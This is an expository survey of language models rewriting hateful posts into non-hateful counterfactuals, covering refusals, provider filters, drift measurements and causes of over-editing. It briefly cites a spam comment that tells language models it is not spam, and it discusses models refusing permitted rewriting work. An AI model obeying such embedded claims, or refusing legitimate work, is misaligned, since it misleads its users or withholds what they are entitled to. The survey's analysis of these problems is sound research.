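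A model should treat a hateful post in a rewriting prompt as material to work on, and decide whether to help based on what the user asks it to do with the post. A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates this, though it was written for a different problem. Under the rule, instructions inside quoted text have no authority. In one example, a model has to decide whether a comment is spam, and the comment includes a claim, addressed to language models, that it is not spam. The model should ignore the claim and answer "yes".

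### Filters, and how to tell the causes apart

Many commercial services use filters, usually smaller classifiers, to scan the user's request, the model's answer or both. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that it may block requests this way, partly because the model often has too little context to recognise misuse. A filter trained to detect hate could flag the post in a rewriting prompt, just as the target classifier did.

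Researchers can directly distinguish some of the causes through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each with its own signal.

| What stopped the request | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|
| A filter that monitors the answer as the model writes it | A response with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category and an explanation |
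| A check on the input, including one for copyright | An error with a code in the 400 range |
| The model itself | Ordinary text, such as an apology |

A program can easily misread the filter's signal. A blocked answer arrives as a technically successful response and is listed among the successes in a batch of requests, so a count of errors would miss it. The filter may also step in after the model has begun to write. A program that doesn't check for this could save a partial rewrite as a complete one, and the partial text of a hateful post may well pass the target classifier.

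Anthropic says that resending a request blocked by a filter to the same model will usually fail, and that refusals will continue until the user removes the offending message from the conversation. An explanation pipeline that feeds failed candidates back to the model, as *iFlip* does, should therefore start a new conversation for each post, because one blocked post could otherwise cause refusals for the harmless ones after it.

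Where a provider sends no such signals, researchers can run an open model on their own computer. No provider's filter applies there, so any refusals must come from the model and its prompt. Researchers can also keep the post fixed and vary the instruction, for example by asking the model to count the words, translate the post or remove the hate. If all these requests fail, the post itself is probably the trigger. If only the request to remove hate fails, the instruction matters as well. Neither result distinguishes a learned refusal from a commercial service's filter, since the post can trigger either.

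Comparing access routes can also help explain a refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate an ethnonationalist claim through its website but not through the programming interface. If both routes used the same version of the model, something outside the model must have caused the refusal, such as a filter or the hidden instructions that a company adds to each conversation.

Only the provider could tell which of these explains a refusal. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know whether it has added such instructions, and that it hides the model's full reasoning from them. The public Model Spec may also omit details of OpenAI's policies. Even if a researcher establishes that the model itself refused, only the provider can search the training data for the examples that taught it to refuse.

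### Removing hate and adding it

A full set of counterfactuals for a hate speech classifier would include rewrites in both directions. The rewriter removes the hate from a post to explain why the classifier flagged it, and would have to add hate to a harmless post to explain why the classifier didn't flag it. Researchers who augment training data may also want both kinds, so that each topic appears with both labels.

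Replacing "chinese virus" with "corona virus" makes an existing hateful tweet harmless, while the opposite change creates a new hateful tweet. OpenAI's rules make the same distinction. A model may work with hateful material that the user supplies but may not add any, and there is no "good cause" exception for research.

In 2022, Fryer and colleagues at Google used the language model LaMDA to remove mentions of groups from comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They wanted to find harmless comments that a toxicity classifier flagged because they mentioned a group. They did not ask LaMDA to add marginalised groups to neutral comments, because they feared that it would produce stereotypes or abuse. At least one person checked each generated text in their evaluation and could reject it.

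They removed the mention of the group and kept the label, while a counterfactual rewrite of hateful text should normally keep the group and remove the hate. But their reason applies at least as strongly to hate, since asking a model to make a text hateful is a direct request for abuse, while asking it to mention a group only risks abuse.

Removing hate is safer than adding it, but their examples show how it could also go wrong. In one, LaMDA changed a comment about headscarves and Muslim women to one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. Another comment questioned a man's loyalty because of his supposed ties to Muslims. LaMDA replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court, but kept the suspicion. A model that did the same to a hateful post would replace hate speech against one group with hate speech against another.

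### The case for caution

The best argument for refusing even to remove hate is that the user may want the result in order to evade moderation. A counterfactual rewrite is the smallest change that makes a classifier accept a post, which is also what people need if they want to publish hate without having it deleted. They could use the tweet without its hashtag, for example. A model that sees one request at a time can't tell an auditor from someone trying to evade moderation, and that person could use the model to produce thousands of variants and keep the ones that pass.

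A rewrite may also make hate more respectable. Softening the wording of a racist claim helps it reach readers who would have rejected the original. Someone could also take a data set that pairs hateful texts with harmless versions, swap the two columns, and train a model to make harmless text hateful. The hateful texts in the data set usually exist already, but the trained model could write new ones.

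These arguments justify some refusals, such as when a user asks the model to get a hateful message past a filter or to express contempt for a group in acceptable language. They also justify checking the output for remaining hate.

### Why refusing to remove hate is still usually a mistake

The argument from evasion is much weaker when the user asks the model to remove the hate. If the model succeeds, a person who wanted to spread hate receives a post that no longer does so. If some hate remains, the user already had a more hateful version. OpenAI's reason for its exception applies even more strongly here, because a successful rewrite, unlike a translation of a hateful post, is no longer hateful.

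Refusals also hinder moderators more than people trying to evade a filter. Someone evading a filter needs only one version that passes and can find it by deleting words and trying again. A platform that wants to explain its decisions needs a rewrite for every flagged post, and writing each one by hand takes minutes. A refusal leaves the hateful post unchanged and deprives its author and the moderator of an explanation. Models also refuse more often for posts about some groups than others, which distorts any audit of how the classifier treats those groups.

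A provider could address much of the remaining risk by judging the rewrite instead of the original post. If the rewrite no longer attacks anyone, the hateful words in the request do not justify withholding it. If it still does, the provider could have the model try again or restrict such outputs to approved auditors, who need to see the hateful rewrites that a classifier lets through. Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards for verified users in some fields, and the programmes its policy names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

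## How far do the rewrites drift from the original?

When language models remove hate from a post, they often change far more than is needed to make it non-hateful. In 2023, ChatGPT made nearly five times as many changes as people did when both removed sexism from short texts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, still replaced most of the words when they detoxified Arabic posts, although nobody had asked them to keep their edits small.

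### One tweet, two rewrites

Nguyen and colleagues called ChatGPT's counterfactuals "over-corrective". In their example, the "chinese virus" tweet, they replaced only "chinese" with "corona". ChatGPT wrote a new sentence that begins "If Trump had taken a more proactive and coordinated approach to the pandemic" and concludes that the virus might then have done less harm.

Turning the tweet into ChatGPT's sentence takes 29 word edits. Dividing by the tweet's 16 words gives a distance of 1.8, compared with 0.06 for the one-word edit. The distance can exceed 1 because the rewrite is twice as long as the original. The rewrite still mentions Trump and the virus but drops the nationality, the swearing and the supposed remedy. It isn't hateful, but it criticises Trump's response to the pandemic, whereas the tweet offered him a solution, perhaps sarcastically.

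Nguyen and colleagues printed only this example and gave no rate, so their paper shows that ChatGPT could over-correct but not how often it did. They also rejected Polyjuice's rewrites, because these often made no sense even though they changed few words. In one case, Polyjuice turned "Chinese virus" into "a real christmas virus".

### ChatGPT compared with people

Sen and colleagues measured the drift on a much larger scale, also in 2023. To create counterfactually augmented data, they started from 1,244 sexist texts, 6,503 hateful texts and 5,759 texts that were not hateful. The human rewrites came from two earlier projects, in which crowdworkers had edited the sexist texts and trained experts had edited the hate speech. Sen and colleagues then generated rewrites of the same texts with Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (a small open model from Google) and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time.

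The prompt for ChatGPT and Flan-T5 closely followed the crowdworkers' instructions. It included the instructions to "remove as much hatespeech as possible" and to "make as few modifications to the messages as possible", with a promise of extra points for minimal changes. It also included a worked example, a tweet whose author finds it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. The bad rewrite was about "people" with ugly handwriting. The good one kept both the girls and the boys, and praised beautiful handwriting in either.

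The table gives the average edit distance in tokens and the average similarity to the original.

| Rewriter | Edit distance, sexism | Edit distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

ChatGPT changed about twice as many tokens as people did in the hate speech set and almost five times as many in the sexism set. The sexism figures are better evidence of how it removes abuse, because all of those rewrites went from sexist to not sexist. In the hate speech set, 6,409 of ChatGPT's rewrites were supposed to remove hate and 5,679 were supposed to add it to a harmless text. Some of the second group were refusal messages that the researchers' filter had missed, and replacing a short post with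 a paragraph of apology produces a large edit distance. The set's average of 14.5 may therefore overstate how much ChatGPT changed when it removed hate.

### Large edits that still failed

Two of the researchers checked whether the rewrites had changed the label. They labelled 100 rewrites from each automatic method for each kind of abuse, without seeing the originals, and then settled their disagreements. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 42% of its hate speech rewrites and 14% of its sexism rewrites. With samples of 100, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 52% for hate speech and 8% to 22% for sexism.

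A large edit therefore did not guarantee a label flip. If the sample included attempts both to add and to remove hate, as the full set did, the 42% is not a failure rate for removal alone. It would also count refusals to write hate as failures, because a refusal message is not hateful. The 14% covers only attempts to remove sexism, so it is the better guide to that task.

The two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, changed the text less and failed more often. Across all three automatic methods, 57% of the sexism rewrites and 70% of the hate speech rewrites kept their original label. Excluding ChatGPT's rewrites raises those failure rates to about 79% and 84%. In one typical failure, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which swaps one stereotype for another.

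Despite these failures, the human rewrites of sexist texts show that ChatGPT did not need such long edits to succeed. The earlier projects had checked those rewrites and discarded the invalid ones, and the remaining edits averaged only 2.42 tokens. This comparison somewhat favours people, since the discarded attempts may have been on the hardest texts, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

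### Missing groups and the effect on classifiers

ChatGPT often replaced gendered words with neutral ones, although the prompt gave this as an example of a bad edit. It changed "Women will make more progress by being patient" to a sentence about "individuals", and it replaced a claim that women have more intuition than men with one about "people". In the hate speech set, ChatGPT deleted words for genders and other social groups more often than people or Polyjuice did. When the task was to remove sexism, people frequently deleted such words too. One changed "a Woman's role" to "a coworker's role".

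In training data, these deletions can defeat the purpose of augmentation. If the hateful version of a text mentions Muslims and the harmless version mentions nobody, a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslims" as a sign of hate. Sen and colleagues warn that this could lead classifiers to flag more harmless posts about marginalised groups.

ChatGPT's rewrites were still useful for training. The researchers trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data, each with rewrites from a different source, and tested them on texts from other collections. For hate speech, the classifier trained on human rewrites did best and the one trained on ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic rewrites did best. Classifiers trained on rewrites from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly, probably because so many of those rewrites had the wrong label. Wrong labels thus seem to have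 harmed training more than unnecessary changes did.

Excessive changes may explain why ChatGPT's rewrites did not match the human ones as training data. Sen and colleagues estimated how much each text helped a classifier to predict its label, and found that for hate speech, ChatGPT's rewrites were easier to classify than human ones. They suggest that these rewrites were too easy to teach a classifier much about difficult cases. For example, a sentence saying that intuition varies "regardless of gender" is obviously not sexist, so it does little to teach a classifier where sexism begins.

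### Are GPT-4o mini's rewrites as good as human ones?

Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison for detoxification before they built ParaDeHate. They had GPT-4o mini detoxify the toxic texts from ParaDetox, which crowdworkers had already detoxified. This produced 19,726 new pairs of toxic and detoxified texts. They trained one copy of BART, a smaller language model, on the human pairs and another on the new pairs, and scored both copies' outputs.

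| Measure | Trained on human rewrites | Trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy (share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Content preservation (similarity of embeddings) | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Fluency (share of outputs that a classifier accepts as good English) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models can produce such data with a quality "on par with human annotations". This is defensible if all three measures matter equally, since multiplying the scores gives 0.58 for the human data and 0.62 for the data from GPT-4o mini. Without fluency, the products are 0.82 and 0.69, and the human data is clearly better.

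High fluency is a doubtful advantage here. The fluency classifier was trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences taken mostly from linguistics publications, so it is likely to penalise slang, abbreviations and missing punctuation. On the hateful posts in ParaDeHate, GPT-4o mini's rewrites scored 0.76 for fluency, compared with 0.47 for the unedited posts. A faithful rewrite should sound about as informal as the original, so some of this gain is probably drift, because the model corrected language that it should have left alone.

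A score of 1 means no measurable change in content, so the difference of 0.15 means that the average distance from the original doubled, from 0.15 to 0.30. This gap remained even though GPT-4o mini was supposed to discard any rewrite that had lost the original meaning. However, the scores describe the two copies of BART and measure GPT-4o mini's own writing only indirectly. Many of the texts were also merely rude, and hate speech may be harder to detoxify without losing content.

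ParaDeHate has no human rewrites for comparison, but its baselines suggest how much the posts needed to change. The toxicity classifier accepted 31% of the hateful posts unedited and 65% after the researchers deleted all the toxic words. If no deletion turned an accepted post into a flagged one, deletion was enough for about half of the flagged posts (34 of every 69). Content preservation was 0.96 after deletion, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o mini's rewrites.

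Deletion is still not a good way to detoxify text, because it often breaks the grammar and can leave a hateful claim in place after the slur is gone. But a counterfactual explanation has to show what the target classifier reacted to, and for about half of the flagged posts this classifier reacted to a few words. GPT-4o mini raised the acceptance rate to 98%, so it solved many cases that deletion did not. Where deletion was enough, GPT-4o mini probably changed much more than the classifier required.

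### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study, *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to detoxify 10,500 harmful Arabic posts from collections of hate speech and abuse. Each model rewrote every post in Modern Standard, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic. The number of word edits averaged between 94% and 123% of the original length, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic, compared with 47% in an existing set of 400 Arabic pairs by human annotators.

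The models changed at least twice as much as people did, but this difference does not measure over-correction alone. The prompt asked the models to preserve the meaning, target, stance and sentiment, but did not ask them to make few changes. Three of the four versions also required translation into a particular dialect. The Modern Standard Arabic versions avoid most of that problem, and their figures were 94% for GPT-5 and 119% for Gemini. Some of these versions may still include translation, since several source collections consist of Tunisian, Levantine or Saudi posts. The posts the models rewrote were also far more negative than those in the human set, so they may have needed more editing.

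Human ratings show more clearly how the rewrites changed the content. Three native speakers judged all eight versions of 300 posts and found that 86% to 93% preserved the meaning. They also found new content in 12% to 18% of Gemini's versions, in 13% of GPT-5's versions in Modern Standard Arabic and in about 24% of its dialect versions. Of GPT-5's Gulf versions, 92% preserved the meaning and 25% added something, so at least 16% must have done both, which means that a check for preserved meaning can miss added claims.

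These rates describe the rewrites that remained after quality control. El-Haj had the models try again whenever they refused, summarised the post, changed its meaning substantially or described it from the outside, as in "The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance", so the first attempts probably drifted more.

Embedding similarity barely reflected any of this. The average was between 0.92 and 0.93 for the models and 0.96 for the human set, and no pair scored below 0.75. The same rewrite can score very differently under another embedding model. Each study used a different one, so the scores of 0.67 for ChatGPT, 0.74 for GPT-4o mini and 0.92 for GPT-5 do not show that models have improved.

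People do not always prefer the smaller edit. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5 7B detoxify 60 English texts in two ways. One prompt let it rewrite the whole sentence, and the other listed the harmful words and told it to change only those. Thirty-one people compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The free rewrite won for 39 texts and the restricted one for 15, with no clear winner for the other six.

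When participants favoured one version, their main reason was that the other had changed too much in 21% of judgments and that it had left too much harm in 23%. For detoxification, a longer rewrite can therefore be the right choice. Reducing "You're a fucking waste of space" to "You're a waste of space" leaves the insult intact, and most participants preferred a vaguer sentence about not contributing much. For a counterfactual explanation, the first question is whether the label changed. If removing the swear word had been enough to change it, the short version would have shown the reader that no other edit was needed.

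Park also tested five open models on 300 texts from HateXplain and found the same trade-off. The free rewrites were less similar to the originals in every case, but they also lowered the toxicity score more. *Text Detoxification (2025)* describes a similar contrast between two specialised systems. DetoxLLM removes toxicity well but keeps little of the meaning, while YOPO keeps the meaning but often leaves the toxicity.

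Rewriting a meme can change the picture as well as the text. Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, produced 2,479 harmless versions of hateful memes as training data. They chose memes in which only the caption was hateful. One model described the picture, GPT-4o mini wrote a neutral caption, and Gemini 2.0 Flash created a new meme from the description and the caption. The new picture could therefore lose any detail missing from the description.

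Singh and colleagues had people check 200 of the pairs. Seven of the new memes had no caption. In others, the caption did not fit the picture or a character faced a different way. One original showed a person with a disability but its new version did not, which the researchers call "semantic drift". A classifier can no longer learn from this pair that a picture of a disabled person is harmless without the hateful caption. Most of the classifiers still improved when trained with the extra memes, so training worked here too despite some drift.

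### Five kinds of drift

The changes in these examples fall into five kinds, which edit distance and similarity do not distinguish.

| Kind of drift | Original | Rewrite | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topic | A remedy will scare the "chinese virus" | Trump should have responded better to the pandemic | ChatGPT |
| Reversed stance | "That was a dumb comment" | "That was a thoughtful comment" | Qwen2.5 7B |
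| Removed group | "Women will make more progress by being patient" | "Individuals will make more progress by being patient" | ChatGPT |
| Flattened tone | "like damn can u fight me or something" | "I wish they would share their own opinions" | GPT-4o mini |
| Added moral | World leaders would not take a woman president seriously | World leaders should take every president seriously, whatever their gender | ChatGPT |

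None of these studies counted how often each kind occurs, and a single rewrite can combine several of them. How serious they are depends on the task.

**Changing the topic** is a failure in all three tasks. A detoxified post on another subject loses the original meaning. In training data, the classifier can separate the two versions by subject instead of by hate. An explanation that changes the subject can't show the reader which part of the original mattered.

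Reversing the writer's stance is always an error in detoxification. For example, if "dumb" becomes "thoughtful", the word no longer fits the rest of the sentence, which tells the other person to think before speaking. In a counterfactual rewrite, a reversal is drift only when it changes an opinion unrelated to the hate, such as the opinion of Trump expressed in the tweet.

The "corona" edit by Nguyen and colleagues also removes a group, but it is only one word long and changes the label. Deleting a group name is over-correction only when the label would have changed without the deletion. Researchers can test this by putting the name back in the rewrite and rerunning the target classifier. If the text is still labelled not hateful, the deletion was unnecessary. If the label returns to hateful even though the hostile claim is gone, the classifier is reacting to the name.

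**Flattened tone.** The rewrite keeps the rough meaning but loses the anger, humour or slang. In an example from El-Haj, GPT-5 turned a crude Arabic insult that ends "with my love" into a polite statement of disagreement. The prompt asked GPT-5 to keep the same sentiment, but sentiment classifiers judged about 50% of its Modern Standard Arabic versions negative, compared with between 72% and 75% of the original posts. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the insults themselves had made the posts negative.

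Some rewrites lose the author's voice altogether. In ParaDeHate, GPT-4o mini replaced the author's string of racist and sexist insults against the politician Maxine Waters with a report that Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors".

Readers seem to notice when a rewrite is too polite. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites (2025)*, annotators compared two rewrites of 100 toxic Chinese texts, written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Asked which version better preserved what the author had intended, they chose the one that kept the original tone in 79% of cases and the more polite one in 21%. The question favoured the version that kept the tone, but the result is still relevant because detoxification should preserve the author's intent.

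Some rewrites add a moral that wasn't in the original post. When ChatGPT rewrote a post that said no woman should be president, it withdrew the claim and added that nobody should be disqualified because of their gender and that world leaders should respect every president. Unlike the advice in a partial refusal, this moral is part of the post, so removing it requires another rewrite.

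## Why do models change more than they need to?

Models probably over-correct for several reasons at once. The best evidence is for two of them: prompts often require more than a label flip, and a model usually can't determine how much change the target classifier requires. Models also overshoot when they edit film reviews and tables of house prices, where there is no hate to remove. Safety training may add the mild, moralising tone, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on the size of rewrites. Some hateful posts need large edits, and making them is not over-correction.

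### Safety training

If the raters in safety training prefer polite, approving text, a model may learn to write that way even when the task calls for a blunt sentence with one word changed. This could explain why many rewrites of hateful posts drop the anger and add a moral. But a prompt that asks for detoxified text could have the same effect on a model without any safety training.

The closest experiment concerns replies to hate speech. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had the open model Mistral 7B Instruct answer posts from a white supremacist forum, with and without a guardrail, a short system prompt instructing it to avoid harmful or negative content and to "promote fairness and positivity". They used version 0.1 of the model because it seemed to have had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 test prompts, compared with 20 for version 0.2.

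Seventeen volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Cogency, meaning the amount and logic of the supporting arguments, averaged 3.04 with the guardrail and 3.38 without it. The p-value was 0.017, slightly above the 0.0125 threshold that a strict correction for four comparisons would require (0.05 / 4). Still, the replies without the guardrail were more cogent under all four prompting strategies tested, and the volunteers found them about as polite and suitable as the replies with it.

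The guardrail also made the replies more preachy. Replies with the guardrail contained 58.6% of all phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is crucial to". One of these replies called a racist post harmful and unethical and ended by appealing for a more just society. Without the guardrail, the model instead disputed the post's claim about which people are civilised.

This experiment makes it plausible that safety measures can lead a model to replace a post's specific content with general moral statements when rewriting it, as ChatGPT did with the post about women presidents. It can't show that safety measures make edits longer, because a reply has no original text to stay close to. The guardrail was also an instruction to be positive rather than a result of training, so a model that wrote positively was following its prompt. The result therefore supports the instruction explanation at least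 as well as the safety one.

### Do models over-edit harmless text?

If safety training were the whole cause, over-editing should disappear when the text contains nothing offensive. Studies of self-generated counterfactuals can test this. In them, the same model classifies a text, edits it to try to change its own answer, and then classifies the edited version.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their six data sets, SST2, consists of single-sentence film reviews. Their basic prompt asked for a revised review with the opposite sentiment but did not ask for small changes. For six of the seven models, at least 84% of the rewrites changed the model's own verdict on the sentiment. The successful rewrites differed from the originals by 42% to 80% of the longer text's length,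 depending on the model.

One or two words often decide the sentiment of such a sentence, so these edits look excessive. However, a few words make up a large percentage of a short text, and 42% of a ten-word sentence is only about four words. In five of the six data sets, the edits also tended to grow when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. This suggests that some of the extra changes come from random sampling.

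A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), found less drift with a prompt that did ask for "minimal changes". It tested ten Llama and Qwen models on full-length film reviews and on pairs of sentences. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 12% of a film review on average and flipped its own label 82% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B changed 22% and flipped its label 94% of the time. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, changed half of the text but flipped its label in only 3% of cases.

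Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the models mostly made local edits, which is evidence against a general tendency to rewrite everything. Larger models were much better at flipping the label (a rank correlation of 0.87 with model size), but only slightly better at staying close to the original (0.32). The reviews are long, so changing even 12% of one can mean changing dozens of words.

The example printed with the prompts shows over-editing in a harmless text. The original is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Given the basic prompt, the model changes the description to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which takes seven word edits. A second prompt has the model list the important words before changing them. The result is "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which takes three edits and keeps the remark about the audience.

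Models also over-edit text that isn't hateful, so safety training can't be the only cause. It could still contribute when a model turns a bad review into a good one, because that task does nothing to restrain a bias towards cheerful language. Tables of numbers, such as house prices, avoid this problem because they have no tone.

### Two goals in one prompt

Sen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to remove as much hate as possible while making as few changes as possible. If a post contains hate, no rewrite can fully meet both goals. Leaving the post unedited makes the fewest changes but keeps all the hate, while replacing it with an unrelated pleasantry removes the hate but also discards the original text. The model has to strike a balance between the two goals, which the prompt does not specify.

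A counterfactual rewrite only needs to score below the classifier's threshold for hate. Suppose a post scores 0.92, the threshold is 0.70, and deleting one word lowers the score to 0.65. That deletion completes the counterfactual. But a model told to remove as much hate as possible should make more edits, perhaps six, until the score is close to zero. Those edits follow the instruction, but they are over-correction when the rewrite is meant to explain the classifier's decision.

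The wording of a prompt can affect how much a model changes, as two prompts from neighbouring fields illustrate. *AlignGuard* (2024), a project on the safety of image generators, used a prompt that asks for "a very positive statement" in place of a harmful sentence. The prompt forbids synonyms for the harmful content and allows the result to contradict the original. A model can hardly follow it without over-correcting. *Aligner* (2024), which trains a model to correct other models' answers, instead had GPT-4 neutralise harmful content with "as few modifications as possible" and leave harmless answers alone. Neither prompt was written for counterfactuals of hateful posts, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of wording on that task.

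Mayne and colleagues measured unnecessary changes in tabular data. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each model then had to change the details so that its own prediction would flip. In one prompt, the researchers only requested a counterfactual. In the other, they requested the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it. Their measure of unnecessary change, excess distance, runs from 0 for a perfect counterfactual to 1 for an overshoot that spans the whole data set.

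| Measure | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips on the income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Excess distance of o3's successful edits, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance of o3's successful edits, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance of o3's successful edits, heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Edits that exactly match a smallest possible one, average of all models and data sets | 2.9% | 14.9% |

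Asking for small changes made a large difference. Without that request, the models flipped the label almost every time but changed more than necessary. With it, most edits failed to flip the label, though the successful ones were close to ideal. The exact wording of the prompt mattered much less. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 versions of each prompt with Llama 3.3 70B on the house-price data, and none produced edits that were both reliable and small.

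By contrast, ChatGPT made large edits when rewriting sexist and hateful texts, despite a request for few changes. The wording may explain this, because "as much as possible" requires more than flipping the label. But the models, texts and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Telling a model where to edit can reduce one model's edits but increase another's. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the model to list the words behind its verdict and then change only those. On the one-sentence film reviews, Gemma 2 27B changed 30% of the text with this prompt, down from 72%, and its flip rate fell from 99% to 86%. Llama 3.3 70B changed 66% of the text, up from 42%, and its flip rate fell from 94% to 83%.

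A prompt for a counterfactual should ask the model to change the classifier's label, not to make the text as harmless as possible. No wording can remove the trade-off between flipping the label and keeping the edits small.

### A boundary the rewriter cannot see

Even a well-worded prompt doesn't specify how much a text must change before the target classifier labels it differently. A rewriting model that gets only one attempt can reduce the risk of failure by editing more than seems necessary.

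Suppose a classifier flags ten posts. Five need one edit, two need two edits, two need four and one needs eight. Assume that the rewriter always makes the most useful edits first.

| Strategy | Labels flipped | Unnecessary edits per flipped post |
|---|---|---|
| Always make one edit | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Always make four edits | 9 of 10 | 2.1 |
| Always make eight edits | 10 of 10 | 5.5 |
| Make one edit at a time and check the label after each | 10 of 10 | 0 |

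The first three strategies show the same trade-off as the experiment with tables. Without information about the classifier's decision boundary, a rewriter either fails to flip some labels or makes unnecessary edits. Only the last strategy avoids both problems, because it uses the classifier's prediction.

Some of the models' edits to the tables look like this kind of insurance. When o3 had to edit a house so that its price rose above $1.5 million, and wasn't asked to keep the changes small, it chose the largest house in the data set 46% of the time, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Turning a hateful post into a statement that nobody could object to is a similar over-correction.

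Mayne and colleagues also tested other explanations for the failures. Poor arithmetic can't explain them all, since o3 identified the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. Models without extended reasoning did so in only 58% to 72% of trials, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. Unstable predictions were not the cause. When the researchers varied the wording of the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every version.

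In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but did not seem to try to predict its own answer. It wrote about the decision as if some other, unknown system would make it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its flip rate only from 21% to 23%. In hate speech detection, another system usually makes the decision, and a language model has no obvious reason to predict that system's decisions better than its own.

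On film reviews, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually flipped their own labels even when asked for minimal changes, which seems to contradict this. The boundary is probably easier to guess for sentiment. Almost any classifier will respond when "dull" becomes "engaging", whereas nothing in a description of a house reveals the exact size at which a model's estimate crosses $1.5 million. Hate speech classifiers probably fall between the two. Most will react to a slur, but few people would guess that one might flag a harmless remark because it mentions China.

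If rewriters struggle because they cannot see the classifier's decision boundary, telling them its verdict should help. *iFlip* tested this on film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs, with BERT, a separate and much smaller model, as the classifier. When the language model OLMo2 7B did the rewriting, a single prompt flipped 59% of the labels for film reviews and 31% for news topics. Letting it retry after each failure and stop at its first success raised these figures to 96% and 74%, even without hints about what to change. Hints such as a list of important words often added little. Some of the gain comes from having several attempts, but without the verdict the rewriter would not have known when to stop.

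The edits did not become consistently smaller. Across all its tests with hints, *iFlip* improved the flip rate by 78.8% relative to three earlier methods, but similarity to the original fell by 4.95%. On news articles, written feedback raised Qwen3 32B's flip rate from 16% to 73%, but the similarity of its rewrites to the originals fell from 0.86 to 0.54.

This is partly because the loop flags edits that fail but not edits that go too far, so a first draft that overshoots passes immediately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding the verdict causes failed flips, but weaker evidence that it causes over-correction. A proper test would also have the rewriter undo its changes one by one for as long as the new label held.

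Even when given a list of the words that most influenced BERT's output, the models often rephrased whole sentences. Neither the boundary nor safety training seems to explain this. The models may have had too little training in making small edits. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that detoxification methods often lose a text's meaning when they have no training data for the specific task.

### Hate in the wording and hate in the claim

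Some posts can't be made harmless with a small edit because the hate lies in what they claim rather than in a particular word.

In the sentence "The filthy Canadians next door have repainted their fence," only the word "filthy" is hostile. Deleting it changes one word in nine and leaves an ordinary remark about the neighbours. A model over-corrects if it instead turns the sentence into a statement about welcoming newcomers.

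The post "Canadians lower our wages, crowd our schools and should leave" contains no rude word to delete. As long as it stays about Canadians, no single swap withdraws all three claims. Replacing "lower" with "raise", "crowd" with "improve" and "leave" with "stay" withdraws them, but changes three of the ten words. A rewriter that makes all three changes has reversed the writer's opinion, but it isn't necessarily over-correcting.

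How many edits the second sentence needs also depends on who assigns the label. A lenient classifier might flag only the demand for expulsion and label "Canadians lower our wages, crowd our schools and should stay" as not hateful. A reader who objects to the generalisations would want the other two claims changed as well. The explanation based on the text therefore overlaps with the one based on the hidden boundary, because a rewriter without access to the classifier's label can't determine which of the three claims triggered it.

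Many real posts spread their hostility in this way. Bonaldi and colleagues divided 227 posts from the white supremacist forum into premises and a conclusion, and labelled each part separately. In 43.9% of the posts, both the premises and the conclusion were hateful, so editing only one would leave hate behind. In another 6.6%, the annotators found no part hateful by itself, so a rewriter has no hateful word to remove. One such post compares Irish prisons to luxury hotels and concludes that crime pays. The researchers think the hate in these posts lies in the step from one statement to the next or in a stereotype that the post only implies.

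These posts are not typical of social media, because the researchers took the longest in the collection, kept those that made an argument, and modified some of them. Short posts may more often depend on a few words, as about half of the flagged posts in ParaDeHate did.

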